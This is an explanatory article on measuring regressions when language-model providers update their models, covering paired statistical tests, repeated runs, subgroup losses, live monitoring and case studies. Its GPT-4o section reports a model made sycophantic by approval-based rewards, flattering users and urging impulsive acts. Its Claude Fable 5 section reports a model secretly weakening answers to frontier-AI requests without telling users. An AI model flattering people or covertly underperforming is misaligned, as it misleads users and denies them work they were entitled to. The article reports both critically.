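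The company also has to decide what counts as a correct answer. It should record wrong labels and badly formatted answers separately, because a few lines of code may fix the formatting but not a wrong label.

### Separate new errors from repairs

Suppose the old system sorted 420 of the 500 tickets correctly and the new one sorts 395 correctly. Accuracy has fallen from 84% to 79%. A common way to check whether this could be chance treats the two totals as independent samples:

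*z* = (0.84 − 0.79) / √(2 × 0.815 × 0.185 / 500) ≈ 2.0,

where 0.815 is the average of the two accuracies and 0.185 is the corresponding error rate. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would appear in about 4% of comparisons, so the evidence is only just below the usual 5% threshold.

But the samples aren't independent, because both systems sorted the same tickets. The company can therefore compare them ticket by ticket:

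| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 380 | 40 | 420 |
| Wrong before | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| Total | 395 | 105 | 500 |

The two systems did equally well on 445 tickets, which therefore give no evidence about which system is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 55. If the update had no overall tendency to help or harm, each of these tickets would be as likely to be a repair as a new error, like the toss of a coin. The test compares the actual imbalance with what 55 tosses would usually produce:

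*z* = (40 − 15) / √(40 + 15) ≈ 3.4.

An imbalance this large would occur by chance about once in a thousand comparisons. The paired test gives stronger evidence from the same answers because it removes the variation between easy and difficult tickets, which affects both systems alike.

A small *p*-value doesn't mean the loss is large enough to matter. The 95% interval for the fall in accuracy runs from about 2.1 to 7.9 percentage points. If the company decided beforehand that it could accept a loss of two points, it should reject the new version. If it could accept five, it needs more tickets to decide. A small test can easily miss a loss of this size. With 100 tickets in the same proportions, there would be eight new errors and three repairs, and *z* would be only 1.5.

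*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls each new error a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the number of these errors divided by the number of questions the old version answered correctly, here 40/420, or 9.5%. One of the paper's examples is a school arithmetic problem about a teacher with five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 gave the right total of $7,425. Its successor, Qwen 3, gave $2,925, the total if the teacher taught only five classes from Monday to Friday.

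Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would predict such flips, which might have let customers test fewer cases. They tried the model's confidence and several measures of how far the two versions' outputs and internal activity had diverged. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while differences between the two versions' probabilities were more often useful for harder mathematics and code. No signal was best for every task or every update. Many of the signals also require access that closed APIs don't give, so a customer of a closed model still has to run the cases.

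### Run each prompt more than once

Some tickets change from right to wrong without any update. Suppose a mixed complaint gets the right label in 70% of runs, both before and after a change. If the company runs it once before and once after, the label will go from right to wrong in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of comparisons, and from wrong to right equally often. In a test with 100 such tickets, the company should expect 21 apparent new errors and 21 apparent repairs even if the system hasn't changed.

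These false flips tend to cancel in the total, but they can hide a small real change and waste the time of anyone who studies the new errors. Repeated runs reduce their number. If the company ran each ticket 11 times on each system and used the majority label, it would expect only about seven false errors and seven false repairs.

The company should therefore begin by comparing the old system with itself. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), using GPT-3.5 on opinion-survey questions. Two runs of the March 2023 version differed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%. The March and June versions differed on 27%, far more than chance variation would explain.

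A single run at temperature zero isn't a good substitute, because it can miss a change that leaves the most likely label the same. Cacioli compared this single-run test with ten runs per question at a temperature of 0.7. He judged the ten runs with a method clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really improved, which divides the change in a score by its standard error. The single-run test flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 (25%) of them showed no reliable change over ten runs. It also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that changed reliably.

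Those percentages are rough, because Cacioli used one standard error for all the questions. For the two Llama versions, a difference of two correct answers in ten counted as reliable. If both versions get a question right half the time, their scores on it will differ by at least that much in about half of all comparisons by chance alone. So some of the changes that the single-run test "missed" were probably noise, although most of the changes he counted were at least twice that size.

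Collecting ten answers to each of 500 tickets still gives a sample of 500 cases. The company can calculate how much the share of correct answers changed for each ticket, then use the average and spread of those 500 differences to test whether the update affected accuracy.

### How an average can improve while one group loses

The next step is to see where the errors fall. Here is one way the 500 tickets might divide:

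| Type of ticket | Number | Right before | Right after | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One problem, in English | 300 | 270 | 273 | 5 | 8 |
| Two problems, in English | 100 | 72 | 47 | 28 | 3 |
| Other languages | 100 | 78 | 75 | 7 | 4 |

Most of the drop in accuracy came from tickets that describe two problems, such as a double payment and a failed login. Accuracy on these fell from 72% to 47%, while the changes in the other two groups could easily be due to chance. The company could keep the new system for simple tickets and send the others to a person, or rewrite the part of its instruction that covers tickets with two problems.

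The overall result also depends on the mixture of tickets. If *w* is a group's share of the work and *d* is the change in its accuracy, the total change is

*D* = Σ *w* × *d*.

The company may have deliberately included many difficult tickets in its test. If only 8% of its real tickets describe two problems in English, 12% are in other languages and the rest are simple, the expected loss is about 1.6 points rather than 5, though customers with two problems are served just as badly.

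Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy falls for one group. If accuracy rises by three points on the 90% of tickets in English and falls by 12 points on the 10% in Portuguese, the average rises by 1.5 points. The provider can truthfully announce an improvement even though Portuguese-speaking customers wait longer for an answer.

Real updates can raise a model's overall score while making it worse in one subject. In Cacioli's test, Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall, but in physics about two questions improved for every three that got worse. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 overall but did worse in law. The evidence for the Qwen loss is weaker, because randomly swapping the version labels could produce as many worsened questions as Cacioli found across the four subjects.

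Commercial services showed the same problem before chatbots became common. For *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) collected about 1.76 million predictions from speech, image and text services between 2020 and 2022. Performance shifted in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset they examined. Google's speech service recognised 30.1% of one set of spoken digits in 2020 and 54.3% in 2021, but the gap in accuracy between speakers with different accents widened. Microsoft's image service became about 10% more accurate on a large set of photographs, but the gap in accuracy between photographs of men and women also widened.

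#### Finding groups nobody thought to check

A company can break down results only by the types of case it has recorded. Providers' release notes are little help. Microsoft described one update to its image service only as "general performance and AI quality improvements".

In *Model ChangeLists*, Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024) proposed that providers publish a searchable list of the kinds of input on which a new version does better or worse. Their software sorts similar inputs into clusters and looks for those where the two versions perform differently. A person then names each cluster, such as "historic photographs", and labels a few examples to check that the name fits.

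The team tried this on six updates to commercial image and language services and found 63 groups of inputs on which an update significantly worsened performance. For example, Google's image service became 17.7 points less accurate at tagging people in black-and-white pictures, which would matter to a newspaper searching its archive. An update to OpenAI's GPT-3 improved its score on 21.2% of questions and raised its average, even though its score fell on 14% of them. Scores on geography questions improved most under OpenAI's update and least under one from the Canadian company Cohere, so one provider's update was a poor guide to another's.

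Searching through many groups raises false alarms, just as repeated monitoring does. To guard against them, the company can look for suspicious groups in one half of its tickets and test those groups on the other half.

### Regression tests for prompts

Software engineers use regression tests to check that a new version still does what the old one did. A single failure normally means that someone has introduced a fault. Ma and colleagues argue that this rule doesn't work for language models, because almost every update breaks some answers. In their study of toxicity labels, 87.9% of the updates that raised a prompt's accuracy also turned at least one right answer into a wrong one.

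They propose testing groups of similar cases and failing a test only when the group's score falls by more than an agreed amount. Their results show why an overall score isn't enough. Only 41 of the 1,000 online comments they used were toxic, so a program that labeled every comment "non-toxic" would have been 95.9% accurate, higher than any of the 20 combinations of model and prompt they tried. In a second set, taken from the programming site GitHub, toxic discussions made up only 42.5% of the set but accounted for 90% of the new errors.

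One update also had opposite effects on the two sets. The change from OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised average accuracy by 11.8 points on the comments and lowered it by 16.8 points on the GitHub discussions. A company that moderates programming forums would have chosen the worse model for its task by relying on the results for the comments.

Ma and colleagues also recommend that developers keep old versions of their prompts and retest them with each model. A detailed instruction was the best of four prompts on the comments with each of four older models, but with the newest model it scored 8.7 points lower than a simple instruction followed by two examples. If scores drop after an update, the company may therefore need to change its prompt rather than its provider.

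Repeated tests cost money, but the company can choose its requests more carefully. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) compared commercial services in 2020 and 2021 and found that accuracy had changed by more than one point in 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset. IBM's speech service lost about seven points on one set of spoken digits, partly because it had begun to mistake "four" for "five". An accuracy score would not have revealed that mistake, so the researchers compared confusion matrices, tables that count how often the model gives each label to cases of each true type.

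Filling in such a table can take many requests. Their method, MASA, divides the cases into groups by true label and difficulty and samples more from groups where the answers vary. The best number of requests for a group is proportional to *w* × *s*, where *w* is the group's share of the cases and

*s* = √(1 − Σⱼ *q*ⱼ²),

with *q*ⱼ the share of its answers that have label *j*. Suppose simple payment complaints get "billing" 95% of the time and "account" 5%, while mixed complaints get each label half the time. Then *s* is about 0.31 for the first group and 0.71 for the second. If the groups are equally large, the company should spend about 30 of every 100 requests on the simple complaints and 70 on the mixed ones. In tests on real services, MASA needed up to 90% fewer requests than random sampling for the same precision.

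### Whether ChatGPT got worse in 2023

The best-known attempt to measure a model update began when users were already complaining that GPT-4 had deteriorated. In July 2023, Chen and colleagues published a comparison of the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. They revised and extended it in October. These are the revised results, in percent:

| Task | What they measured | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
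|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number | Accuracy | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Counting "happy" numbers | Accuracy | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions | Direct answers | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Opinion survey | Answers given | 97.6 | 22.1 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Short programs | Ran without editing and passed | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| Questions needing several searches | Exact match | 1.2 | 37.8 | 22.8 | 14.0 |
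| US medical exam | Accuracy | 86.6 | 82.1 | 54.3 | 54.7 |
| Visual puzzles | Exact match | 24.6 | 27.2 | 10.9 | 14.3 |

A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. The researchers told the model to think step by step for both kinds of number problem. The June version of GPT-4 mostly did not follow this instruction, and its average answer about primes shrank from 638 characters to four.

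Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that the many readers who took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable were confusing capability with behaviour. Capability is what a model can do under some prompt, and behaviour is what it does in response to a particular one. A model acquires most of its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training. Providers then adjust its behaviour through frequent, cheaper fine-tuning. An update can therefore change a model's behaviour while leaving its capabilities much the same.

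For example, all 500 numbers in the original test of primes were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got full marks. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The March version listed the possible divisors and then answered without dividing by any of them. On this evidence, neither version could do the task, and the update had only reversed the guess.

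They also objected to the coding test. The June version tended to wrap its code in formatting marks that make it display neatly in a chat window. The researchers had sent each answer to an automatic judge, which rejected the marks, without checking whether the code inside was correct.

#### What the revision settled

In the October revision, Chen and colleagues responded fairly directly to the complaint about code by removing the extra text. With that text gone, the share of GPT-4's programs that passed rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. On these 50 problems, at least, GPT-4 had become better at programming and worse at following the instruction to return only code.

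The revision added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random from 1,000 to 20,000, to the test on primes. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, which confirms the tendency Narayanan and Kapoor found.

The March score may not reflect a real ability to test for primes. About two thirds of the composite numbers in that range are even or end in five. A model that called those composite and every other number prime would score about 84% on the revised test, almost exactly what the March version scored. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out such easy numbers for this reason. The revised test therefore shows that GPT-4's behaviour changed a lot, but not that it lost an ability to test for primes.

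Chen and colleagues added a test of simple instructions, and strict scoring affected it too. When they asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets, the share of answers they accepted fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but began the word with a capital letter.

A change in a model's behavior can break a product even when the model has lost no ability. A company that ran GPT-4's code automatically would have seen its success rate fall from 52% to 10%, even though the code was better. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it does little for frustrated users to hear that the ability still exists but needs a new prompt. Users can often work around a change in behavior by adapting the prompt or stripping out the formatting marks, but they need another model if the ability is gone.

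### Regressions between newer models

The models in the 2023 dispute are long out of date, but recent updates still overturn correct answers. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, gave successive versions of four model families a task from research on search engines. The model reads a query and a passage and grades the passage's relevance from 0 to 3. An answer counts as right only if it matches the human grade exactly. These are some of their results with an unchanged prompt that asks for the grade directly:

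| Update | Right, 2019 queries | Right, 2020 queries | Went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 60.3% to 38.7% | 28.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 58.1% to 42.8% | 59.5% to 48.8% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23.0% to 35.9% | 23.8% to 40.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% to 54.1% | 58.8% to 62.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% to 46.7% | 51.6% to 51.2% | 2.3% |

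The numbers fit only if the last column is a share of all grades, although Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the older model's correct grades. The move to GPT-5 Mini lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, but losing 28% of the correct grades would lower it by at most 17. If the 28% is a share of all grades, GPT-5 Mini misgraded nearly half of the passages that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly.

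The same update had a different effect with another prompt, which asked the model to rate how well the passage answered a list of questions and then converted the ratings into a grade. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini was more accurate than GPT-4o Mini on both sets of queries, although 11.5% of grades still went from right to wrong.

The change from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash suggests that small updates disrupted the task less. To check for noise, Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash model three times on the 2019 queries. Total accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points, so noise can't explain large changes in the totals. But individual grades can change in both directions and cancel out in the total, so some of the 2.3% may still be due to chance.

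They also tried to find out why the newer Gemini models went wrong. With the direct prompt, the most common fault was giving too much weight to one detail, which occurred in 31.3% of the new errors. With the list of questions, the written reasoning was sound but the grade contradicted it in 18.3% of the new errors. These percentages are tentative because Gemini 3.8 Flash classified the errors and the researchers checked only 50 by hand. Still, they suggest that a company should read a sample of its new errors before rewriting a prompt, since the two faults would need different corrections.

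### Research that depends on a changing API

An update can also undermine published research, especially when researchers use the API to take measurements. Perspective, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity, became a standard tool for comparing language models. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored old texts with Perspective to see whether the scores had changed.

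RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to provoke toxic text from models. Perspective had rated 21,744 of the openings as toxic by September 2020. In February 2023 it rated only 11,676 of the same openings as toxic. The service had changed how it scored toxicity, but the published labels still reflected the old scoring.

This matters when researchers combine old and new scores. Suppose a team uses today's Perspective to score a new method for making a model less toxic, but copies the scores of rival methods from a paper published two years earlier. The new method may look better only because the service has become more lenient. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a method called UDDIA only months after it was published, along with the older methods it had been compared with. UDDIA's worst-case toxicity score fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, though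 its text had not changed. The older methods' scores also fell, and UDDIA compared less well with them than it had originally.

HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time, had the same weakness because it scored each model's text only once, when the model joined. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the text from all 37 models in April 2023, the measured share of toxic output changed for 13 of them, and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd. Most of the score changes were small, but many models had such similar scores that small changes reordered them.

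The remedy is to keep the original texts and rescore them all with the same version. Pozzobon and colleagues ask researchers to publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring. They also recommend that maintainers of benchmarks like HELM keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore every earlier model and mark or remove any result they cannot update.

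Saved texts aren't enough to fully reproduce an experiment on the language model itself. Other researchers can score the old answers again, but they can't ask the model a new question once the provider has retired it. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months at the time, which made research on them hard to reproduce. A researcher who expects others to check a result can also run the experiment on a model with downloadable weights, so that at least part of the work remains repeatable.

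## Monitor the system in use

The comparison of 500 saved tickets shows how the new system handled them on the day of the test. The company also needs to know whether the sorter still handles customers' complaints well after that day. Sending the fixed probe set every hour can't show this, because the probes stay the same while the customers, their tickets and the surrounding software change.

Suppose the sorter gets 90% of simple tickets right and 72% of tickets that describe two problems. In spring, two-problem tickets make up 20% of the total. In summer the company introduces a subscription that many people find confusing, and the share rises to 40%. Overall accuracy falls from 86.4% to 82.8%, although the served system hasn't changed at all. If *w* and *a* are a group's share and accuracy before, and *w*′ and *a*′ are the same figures afterwards, the total change splits exactly into two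 parts:

Σ *w*′*a*′ − Σ *wa* = Σ *w*′(*a*′ − *a*) + Σ *a*(*w*′ − *w*).

The first sum on the right is the effect of the sorter doing better or worse on the same types of ticket. The second is the effect of a change in the mix of types. Here the first is zero and the second is −3.6 points. A company that records each ticket's type can do this calculation every week.

Changes in the customer's own software can have a much larger effect. GPT-5.6 Sol at first scored badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to two settings in the harness. One kept the model's earlier reasoning, and the other turned on compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary when space runs out. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the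 official leaderboard had got past the first.

Some changes also reach only some of a provider's customers. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in its programming tool, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work. The two versions share a name, so OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes them by month. Probes sent through Codex that week would not have tested the model that ChatGPT's users had just received.

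### Reading probes and outcomes together

The company therefore needs a second set of measurements, taken from real use. For the ticket sorter, these live outcomes could be the share of tickets that staff move to another desk and the share of customers who write again within two weeks. Together with the probes, they give four combinations:

| | Live outcomes unchanged | Live outcomes changed |
|---|---|---|
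| Fixed probes unchanged | No sign of a change large enough to detect | New kinds of input, an edit to the company's own software, or a provider's change that the probes did not meet |
| Fixed probes changed | A harmless change in the served system, or a change in the test itself | Probably a change in the served system that affects the task |

Customers and providers argue most about the cases in the top right cell, because both can be right. This happened in spring 2026, when Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to changes outside the API.

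The bottom left cell includes faults in the monitor. Anthropic ran the SWE-bench repair tasks on computers with up to five times the usual memory. The model scored 1.54 points higher with the most memory than with the least, over 227 problems with ten attempts each. A company that moved its probes to a better computer might see a similar rise in scores, while its users would notice no change.

Even the bottom right cell can mislead, since a harmless update may happen in the same week as a confusing new subscription. If the company has pinned a snapshot, it can check by sending a small share of live tickets to both the alias and the snapshot. Both receive the same tickets through the same software, so a growing gap between their results suggests that the model behind the alias has changed. This method fails if the provider changes something that affects both, such as a shared filter, and it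 stops working when the provider retires the snapshot.

Measured outcomes in live use also depend on which results the company counts. OpenAI had data from real use of a GPT-4o update before releasing it, and the data favoured the update.

### GPT-4o's update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It was one of five major updates since May 2024, all under the same name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI considered this a safety risk, particularly for people with mental health problems or a strong emotional reliance on the chatbot.

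The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had kept the flattery in check. In some conversations, ChatGPT's memory of the user made the problem worse.

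Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. It also A/B tested the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

Some of the staff who try each model by hand before launch reported that this one's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI chose the numbers over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

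The A/B test was a weak check for this fault because part of its evidence came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the new reward used. If training teaches a model to win approval, a trial that measures approval will probably favour it whether or not its advice is good. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's shorter first account, attributes the mistake to too much weight on short-term feedback. A user may enjoy being told that quitting their job is a brave idea but think differently a few weeks later.

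OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. It spent the weekend watching early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the hidden instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and in less than a week they could have used the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions and the old model again, all under the name GPT-4o.

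OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and its release notes had too little detail. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good.

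### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

OpenAI's update reached every user of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so complaints accumulated within days. Anthropic's three infrastructure faults later that year each affected only some requests, and the company took weeks to find them.

The largest began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers that could handle conversations of up to a million tokens, and a routing error sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to them, where the answers were worse. According to Anthropic, this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

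About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. This could happen even if only a small share of requests were misrouted, because each programmer sends so many. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted at random, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request after sending about 44.

But the routing was "sticky", so after one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, the next would probably go there too. One programmer could keep getting poor responses while a colleague with the same model and settings had no trouble. Stickiness also weakens a monitor that sends all its questions in one conversation, because they may all reach the same server. The monitor should open a new session for each question and spread the sessions over the day.

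The share of misrouted requests also depended on the host. For Sonnet 4, it peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Someone carefully monitoring Sonnet 4 on Vertex AI would almost certainly have found nothing wrong, and could have wrongly concluded that customers who used Anthropic directly were unaffected too.

The other two faults began in late August and affected the step that picks the next token. One was a configuration error that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. This fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 for about nine days.

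The last fault was harder to reproduce. Anthropic spreads each model over many chips, which have to find the most probable tokens together. Some of the calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so the chips could get different answers for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes left out. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers fixed what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug, in which a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. This happened only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

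#### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic's usual benchmarks did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Rare faults also have little effect on an average score. A fault that ruins 0.8% of answers lowers the average by at most 0.8 points. A 500-question test on which the model scores 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a drop that small would be indistinguishable from noise. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

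Its privacy rules also limit when engineers can read customers' conversations, especially unreported ones, so the engineers often couldn't see the bad answers they needed to reproduce. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, which made the complaints look random. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's load balancing change.

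Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working installations from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. Where a test runs matters as much as how sensitive it is, because a test on a separate, healthy server can't reveal a routing error. The company also asked users to keep reporting bad answers, because their descriptions had helped it isolate the faults.

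### Complaints about Codex with no single cause

Complaints may also increase when there is no large fault. In the autumn of 2025, more and more users reported that Codex had become worse around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September. OpenAI's staff saw no sign of this in their own use or in the main product figures, but assigned a team to investigate full-time for a week. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

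They found several smaller problems. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI removed it. A bug in the software that forces answers into a required format could push the model into an unfamiliar sequence of tokens, after which it might switch from English to Korean mid-sentence. This affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. More sessions were using compaction, which summarizes earlier context, and tests confirmed that performance fell with each further summary in a session.

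Users were also connecting more external tools to Codex, and simpler setups had done better in OpenAI's tests. Someone who added six tools in September could have got worse results from the same model. Some people complained that tasks took longer, although the measured delay per request had fallen. In a few of their sessions, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits.

The OpenAI team changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it, and began sorting more than 100 reports a day. They analyzed how hourly user retention related to the model, software version, operating system, time of day, hardware and subscription plan. They also ran tests on each combination of server cluster and hardware. OpenAI moved all its staff to the same setup as the public, because employees with a different configuration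 could use the tool all day without encountering a fault that affected customers.

After reviewing more than 100 code changes to the API and its libraries, the team also found two extra line breaks around the description of the available tools. Further analysis showed no effect on performance, but a sensitive change detector might well have flagged them.

### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's faults in 2025 and most of the problems with Codex were accidents. In June 2026, however, Anthropic deliberately made Claude Fable 5 less useful for certain requests and chose not to tell the people who sent them. Fable 5 was the public version of a more powerful class of models that Anthropic had at first considered too dangerous to release.

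On 10 June, the day after Fable 5's release, Willison (2026) highlighted a passage in its 319-page system card about requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", such as building software to train a large language model or designing chips for that training. When safeguards detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Fable 5 openly passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. For frontier development requests, it would keep answering, but less effectively and without notifying users.

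The system card named three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. A steering vector adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adds a small set of trained weights, so requests on this subject would in effect go to a slightly different model. In each case the model name, format and price could stay the same, and a weakened answer would look like an ordinary poor one.

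Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The system card described the limits, so a customer who read that section would know that Anthropic might weaken some answers but could not find out which ones.

#### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up AI development as a whole. In a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the company worried that it might help other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe the risk was. It added that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing the ban through safeguards would avoid helping those most willing to break it.

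Anthropic explained the secrecy only after the protests. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. An invisible one could be narrower, the company said, which allowed an earlier release with very few false positives. This makes some sense, because someone who can see each refusal can keep rewording a request until it passes. But customers who don't know that a safeguard has acted can't report its mistakes, so outsiders couldn't check the claim about false positives.

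Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models and writes Interconnects, called the policy "anti-science". He accepts that Anthropic may restrict its models and finds the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity consistent, though irritating. He objects mainly to making a model less capable without telling the user, and asks why Anthropic did not use the same visible fallback for AI research.

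Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected other criticism. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the claim that companies use talk of safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led an Anthropic project to build an AI scientist, feared that medical researchers would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

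Within about a day of the release, Anthropic apologised and told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". When its safeguards flag a request as frontier development, the request now visibly falls back to Opus 4.8, and the API returns a reason for the refusal. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. Anthropic kept the underlying restriction, which Willison would have preferred it to drop. Lambert credited the company for correcting its mistake quickly but thought it had not fully restored trust.

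### How many requests it takes to meet a rare change

If a change affects a share *f* of traffic, the chance that *n* randomly chosen requests all miss it is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For the original Fable 5 limits, *f* is 0.0003, and 1,000 requests miss them with probability

0.9997^1000 ≈ 0.74.

To have a 95% chance of including at least one affected request, the monitor needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9997 ≈ 10,000.

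A handy approximation for small shares is *n* ≈ 3/*f*. Applied to the cases above, the exact formula gives these figures:

| Change | Share affected | Chance that 1,000 random requests miss it | Requests for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 routing, worst hour | 16% | Almost zero | 18 |
| Sonnet 4 routing, early August | 0.8% | 0.03% | About 370 |
| Codex language switching | Under 0.25% of sessions | At least 8% | At least 1,200 sessions |
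| Sonnet 4 routing on Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 16% | About 1,700 |
| Fable 5 limits | 0.03% | 74% | About 10,000 |
| Sonnet 4 routing on Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% | Over 99% | At least 750,000 |

Sending an affected request is much easier than recognising one. Among 10,000 random requests to Fable 5, about three would have received a weakened answer, and far more would probably have received poor answers for ordinary reasons. If the limits reduced the success rate on affected requests from 80% to 60%, the overall rate would have fallen by 0.006 percentage points, too little to show in any average that a customer could afford to measure.

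The calculation also assumes that every request is equally likely to be affected, but the Fable 5 limits depended on the subject. Suppose the affected organisations made up 0.1% of customers, sent 0.1% of the traffic and accounted for all the weakened requests. The limits would then have affected 30% of their requests, and each organisation would have had a 95% chance of getting a weakened answer within nine requests. The company that sorts complaints could have sent ten million tickets without getting one. A monitor should therefore take extra samples from subjects where a provider has a reason to treat requests differently.

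### Effort settings and trials on some users

A provider can also give different users different amounts of computation under the same model name. Anthropic's *Claude Code effort level and model selection* describes effort levels that run from low to max. The provider chooses the setting that each level stands for. Maier notes that medium, the Claude Code default in March 2026, stood for 85. If a provider changed that number, a customer's log would still show "medium".

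Providers often try such settings on some users before deciding whether to adopt them. The Claude Code maintainer who posts as bcherny publicly announced Anthropic's plan to test high effort for Teams and Enterprise customers, so the plan is poor evidence of a secret trial. The maintainer also acknowledged that those customers would use more tokens and wait longer.

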